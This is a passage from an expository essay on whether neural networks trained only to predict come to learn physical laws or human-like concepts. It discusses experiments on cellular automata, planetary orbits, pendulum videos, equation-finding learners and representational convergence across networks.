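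### Three rules of eight bits each

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. They started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps and trained neural networks of the kind used in language models to predict the final row from the first. Each data set had 100 million tokens (the units these networks read). With no time limit, the three rules they compared would be equally easy to predict, because a short program could store any of them in eight bits and apply it in a loop to get the exact answer.

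They could not search through all programs, so they estimated epiplexity from the training itself. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between the network's loss curve during training and its final loss. For instance, if the loss fell in a straight line from 1 bit per token to 0.6 over a million tokens, the area would be 200,000 bits. The other method counts the bits needed to describe a training run that produces the network. It is more rigorous and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

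| Rule | Behaviour | What the network learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Nearly everything, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Almost nothing | Low | Maximal |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | More and more, slowly | High | Medium |

Rule 30 is also one of the sixteen rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-grained version. This agreement suggests that the two tests may measure the same thing, but three rules are too few to show it.

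A further problem is that a camera never sees the whole state of the world. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network. The network learned to predict as well as anyone could, but the computation required grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried every combination of values for the hidden cells and discarded those that didn't fit. Ten hidden cells allow 1,024 combinations, and the hidden molecules in a woodland allow far more than any computer could try. Epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden, because the network had to learn to infer them as well as to apply the rule.

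Hidden information can also lead a predictor to a strategy that the program generating the data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols, in which the current symbol set the probabilities for the next, and gave the network some of those probabilities. The network learned to use the ones it had and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The generating program already had all the probabilities, so it didn't need to estimate any.

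However, structure is a small part of what a camera records. When Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small pictures at the same computing budget, the pictures had the most total information and the least epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was random to the network, mostly the exact values of pixels. In a separate estimate for much larger data sets, video had even less epiplexity than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat so much. A human-level model of a woodland video may therefore be small compared with the noise it can't predict.

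The experiment most relevant to the choice between physics and people used rule 54 again, with two kinds of network. One predicted the final row directly, while the other could write out the rows in between, which let it apply the rule step by step if it had enough computation. With small computing budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues attribute the rise to the network learning more kinds of moving pattern and more of their collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the eight-bit rule and now had enough computation to run it.

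Finzi and colleagues consider such a drop unusual. With natural data and realistic limits on running time, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. Predicting a woodland camera's data by simulating everything would take at least about 10^120 steps on a quantum computer, and perhaps vastly more on an ordinary one. Any predictor limited to fewer steps has to use approximations, which may be summaries of the kind Wentworth calls natural abstractions. The limit on steps ensures only that these approximations take little computation and are useful for prediction, so some of them may be patterns people have no word for.

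## Neural networks trained to predict

Trained neural networks are approximate predictors of this kind that people can inspect. Training starts with random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them step by step to raise the probability the network gives the data, which shrinks the noise term in Hutter's total. Ordinary training doesn't penalize program length and may end far from the shortest program for a stream, so experiments on networks can't show what that program contains. They can still show whether learners with limited size and data acquire physical laws, human-like concepts or something else, and so whether the argument's conclusion applies to them.

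### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on a stream of data whose laws are known. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 tokens. The network, a transformer (the kind behind language models) with 109 million weights, learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

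The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R², the share of the variation that they account for, above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it on new tasks. A few examples never determine the answers for all other cases, so a learner's answers for those cases reveal its tendencies. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team made 100 data sets of 100 examples each. They labelled the examples in each set with numbers computed from the state, using a different simple formula for each set. They then trained a separate copy of the transformer on each set and recorded its outputs for other orbits. A learner that relies on the state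 should give similar outputs for orbits in similar states, whatever the formula. The transformer often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

A second test concerned Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The team trained the transformer further on known forces, then used software to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include distance. As a check, the team gave the true states to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar training cases. The software recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

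Although a planet's positions don't reveal its mass, which hardly affects its path, the training data included two forces from each test orbit. That left only the effect of distance to work out. The team also trained a transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

We already know a short program for the orbits, so we can compare it with the network. Storing a sequence of 1,000 positions directly takes about 25,500 bits. A program that uses ellipses needs four numbers per planet (the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's starting point) and one for the star's mass. At 20 bits per number, a system of ten planets takes 820 bits, and all ten million systems share the code that turns these numbers into positions. The transformer's weights would take 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each, about 11,000 times Hutter's larger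 figure for the laws of physics. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the network to ancient astronomy, which predicted the planets well for a thousand years by adding circles to circles.

The ellipse program doesn't need a force law either. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and they left out the planets' pull on each other. But the program would still keep track of something equivalent to position and velocity. The transformer's poor use of that state is therefore stronger evidence against it than the missing force law.

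### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the tokens. An untrained transformer has no information that tokens 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained transformer's token representations, they got an R² of only 0.86. A network with coordinates this imprecise can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

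They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers. During training, they added small random errors to the past positions so that the network learned to predict well despite its own earlier errors. Then they varied the context length, the number of past positions the network receives. To see what the network had learned, they used linear probes, which are weighted sums of its internal activity fitted to match a chosen quantity.

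With a context of two positions, the probes recovered the gravitational force with an R² of 0.999. With 100 positions, the figure fell to about 0.9, but the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

and the acceleration depends on the force. A hundred positions allow the network to fit an ellipse and average out the noise, and the longer contexts also gave the better forecasts.

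When the network had enough memory, training it only to predict produced a summary of the whole orbit. The force appeared clearly only when the designers took that memory away. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their data were easier than Vafa and colleagues' data, because every planet orbited the same star and the force depended only on position.

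Neither experiment tests premise 2, which concerns rich streams. A few well-chosen variables are enough to predict a lone planet, as with the thermometer in the box of gas. Newton's law saves the most bits when the same stream also contains tides, falling apples and planets that disturb each other.

Designers can also supply physical concepts directly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer to output each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. They calculated the correct angular momentum from the simulation. Training on this extra output improved the model's forecasts, although the forecasts didn't use it.

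### Pendulums on video

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained networks of 13.5 million weights from scratch on only video of a swinging pendulum, so the networks had to find the pendulum in the pixels without being given its coordinates. Bao then searched their internal states for a quantity that stays constant during each recording but differs between recordings. The search used no information about energy, yet in all three networks it found a quantity that correlated with the pendulum's energy at between 0.967 and 0.975.

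The correlation by itself proves little, because the same search reached values between 0.17 and 0.91 in six untrained networks. Bao's comparison with a pendulum slowed by friction is more convincing, because that pendulum has no such constant quantity and the correlation in networks trained on it was below 0.1. He also nudged the networks' states back towards the starting value during long forecasts. This reduced the error by about 3% in all three networks. Random nudges of the same kind usually increased the error, although a few worked better in one network.

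In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from shaking ceilings. The training rewarded accurate video and included no term for physical laws. A pendulum takes 7.1% longer to complete a swing at 60 degrees than at 10, and one of the tests was whether the generators reproduced this effect. Five of the six did when given two seconds of video, although the effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos.

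Given a single frame, only one generator got this right, in three of the four sets of videos it generated from different random noise. Another left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, though it swung the lamp correctly when given two seconds of video. It had trouble inferring a physical state from pixels, which is the reverse of what a bridge rule does. Li and colleagues judged the generators by behaviour, so the results don't show what form the law takes inside them. A study summarised by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, looked inside a transformer trained on oscillators and found that it computes the matrix exponential, a standard tool for calculating how such systems change over time.

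| Experiment | Stream | Help from the designers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Orbits as tokens | None with the geometry | Accurate forecasts, inconsistent force laws |
| Liu and colleagues, long context | Orbits as numbers | Smooth coordinates, training with noise | Ellipses |
| Liu and colleagues, short context | Orbits as numbers | The same, and a memory of two positions | Forces |
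| Bao | Pendulum video | No physical labels | A quantity close to energy |
| Li and colleagues | Lamp video | Earlier training on other video, data on the ceiling's motion | Correct swings in five of six generators |

### A learner that pays for its theories

Wu and Tegmark (2018), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, built a learner designed to minimise the sum of the bits in its theories and the bits needed to correct its prediction errors. This sum is the same kind of total as Hutter's length plus noise. In most of the test worlds, a ball moves across a plane whose regions have different forces, such as gravity, springs and magnetic fields. The learner receives only the ball's successive positions.

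It begins by training several small networks to predict the ball. For each point, the training rule makes the largest adjustments to whichever network already predicts it best, so each network specialises in a region. A separate classifier learns where each network applies.

The learner then converts the networks into formulas and simplifies the numbers. Describing a fraction m/n takes log₂[(1 + |m|)n] bits, so 3/2 takes 3 bits, while 1.4999917 takes about 33 bits at the usual precision. The learner keeps the fraction if it predicts about as well as the original number. Finally, the learner merges formulas of the same form into a general theory and stores its theories for use in later worlds.

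In one region with a constant force, the learner arrived at

x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + 0.010882

for the horizontal position, and a similar formula for the vertical one. Simplifying the numbers cut the theory from 212.7 bits to 55.6. The error bits also fell slightly, from 2,524.1 to 2,519.6.

The learner solved 92.5% of 40 such worlds, and a world counted as solved only if every whole number and fraction was exactly right. An ordinary network of similar size solved none. The learner's theories had a median length of 198.9 bits, compared with 11,338.7 for the ordinary network, and their mean squared error was more than a billion times smaller. These scores leave out small areas near the boundaries between regions. In a harder set of worlds with a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the learner solved none exactly.

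So penalizing long theories can lead a learner to exact laws that ordinary training misses. But Wu and Tegmark's worlds leave out what makes learning from cameras difficult. The learner receives coordinates instead of pixels and needs no bridge rule. Its bit count covers the numbers in a theory but not the code that interprets them. The laws it finds also describe whole balls and springs, because the worlds contain nothing smaller.

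Later systems search for equations in real data. In *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) applied one to 30 years of daily positions for 308 asteroids and recovered the inverse-square law. A review, *Advanced Techniques in Stability Analysis of Trans-Neptunian Objects* (2026), describes a network that learns a force for each pair of bodies in the Solar System. Software that searches for formulas extracted Newton's law of gravitation from the network, and the formula predicted the orbits better than the network had. Vafa and colleagues point out that the designers of one such network had built in Newton's laws of motion, so it had only the force to learn.

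### Features that match words

Trees and people don't appear in any of these streams. The evidence for human-like concepts comes mostly from networks trained on text and photographs. Wentworth's example of a single neuron that responds to trees is the simplest case, but a concept is often spread over many neurons.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find such concepts. A transformer's internal state at one point in its input is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the transformer trained on orbits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by adding a few patterns from a large dictionary. The dictionary might hold 16,384 patterns, with only 50 used for each list. Researchers look at which inputs activate a pattern. If passages about trees activate the pattern and little else does, they call it a tree feature.

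A feature like this makes a short locator. One pattern of 768 numbers takes about 6,100 bits at eight bits per number, less than a third of the 20,000 bits in the invented example of a tree locator for molecules. Given the whole dictionary, picking one pattern takes only 14 bits, but the dictionary itself takes about 100 million bits and isn't part of the original network. Including it saves bits only if somebody wants to locate thousands of concepts.

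A recognisable feature doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Vafa and colleagues note that the reliability of probes is still in question, and Bao's untrained networks show how much a flexible search can find before any learning. A sparse autoencoder also needs to be tested on untrained networks. People also choose which features to report, and they're more likely to notice the ones they have words for.

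### Do different networks converge?

If networks with different designs and training data ended up organised in the same way, this would suggest that the world determines the organisation. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this happens as networks become more capable, and called the idea the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) restates it as the claim that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that good models of either come to approximate its structure.

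Researchers can't compare two networks' internal numbers one by one, so they compare relations between items. Suppose they have 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they list the ten others that an image network represents most similarly, then the ten captions that a language network represents most similarly to that picture's caption. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about 0.1 items on average. A much larger overlap would mean that the two networks tend to represent the same items as similar.

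In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. To correct for this, they compared the real score with scores obtained after shuffling the pairing between items many times, which leaves only accidental agreement. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall geometry largely disappeared. The overlap between neighbours survived, even between images and text, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match. Networks may therefore agree that an oak is more like a birch than like a bus without agreeing on how much more.

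Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the overall convergence may have disappeared because of how the correction was applied. The score was a maximum over many pairs of layers, and correcting a maximum can remove a trend. They consider overall convergence an open question.

The choice of measure can also determine in advance whether networks count as converging. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a permissive standard makes convergence almost trivial on a finite sample. For instance, if two networks each describe 1,000 pictures using at least 1,000 numbers per picture, some linear transformation will nearly always turn one set of descriptions into the other exactly. Requiring the distances between descriptions to be the same in both networks would be too strict, because networks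 of different designs generally can't meet that standard.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks' representations converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading, in which networks come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Sharing such a model wouldn't establish that they had found the one true description of reality.

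Different networks still agree about which inputs are neighbours, which suggests that bounded learners summarise. Two photographs of oaks have very different pixels, and the trees in them have very different arrangements of molecules, so a network that represents them as neighbours must have discarded most of that detail. But this doesn't explain why different networks make the same summaries.

### Concepts that people put into the data

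One explanation is that people had already made the summaries. A network trained on text receives the word "tree" thousands of times, in sentences by people who could recognise trees, so predicting the next word partly means predicting what people say about trees. The shortest program for such text might still describe physics, but a learner with limited resources would benefit from representing a concept whose name appears so often.

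Photographs also reflect human choices, even without captions. Somebody chose to photograph a tree, put it near the middle of the frame and kept the picture. In a collection of such pictures, the pixels depend a great deal on the kind of object shown, so representing it helps a network predict them. When researchers compare images with captions, the captions add another human choice, since their writers decided what to mention. An image network and a language network could therefore form similar representations because photographers and writers care about the same objects.

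The experiments on orbits and pendulums avoid most of this problem, as does the work on cellular automata by Finzi and colleagues, where networks seem to have learned moving patterns and their collisions. Bounded learners acquired ellipses, forces and a quantity close to energy without any human labels. Physicists have names for all of these, but the experimenters looked for them by name or known properties, so they could have missed variables nobody had thought of.

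Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what else a learner might acquire. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves without showing them the board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. In a separate test, the team further trained a network to output the board. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the real one.

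The team then measured how well the transformer distinguished between boards when it adapted to new tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. Its groups of boards are too coarse to be causal states in Shalizi and Moore's sense, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later. So a network that learns to predict one step ahead can form a summary that suits its task but leaves out part of what a human player would see on the board.

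A fairer test for trees would use film from unattended cameras, without captions or selected scenes. Researchers could train one network on this film and another on ordinary photographs, and compare how many bits are needed to specify a tree locator in each. Repeating the search on an untrained network would show how much of the result comes from the search itself. If the locator were short only in the network trained on photographs, the tree concept would probably have come from the photographers. If it were equally short in both trained networks, that would be much better evidence that bounded learners arrive at trees on their own.
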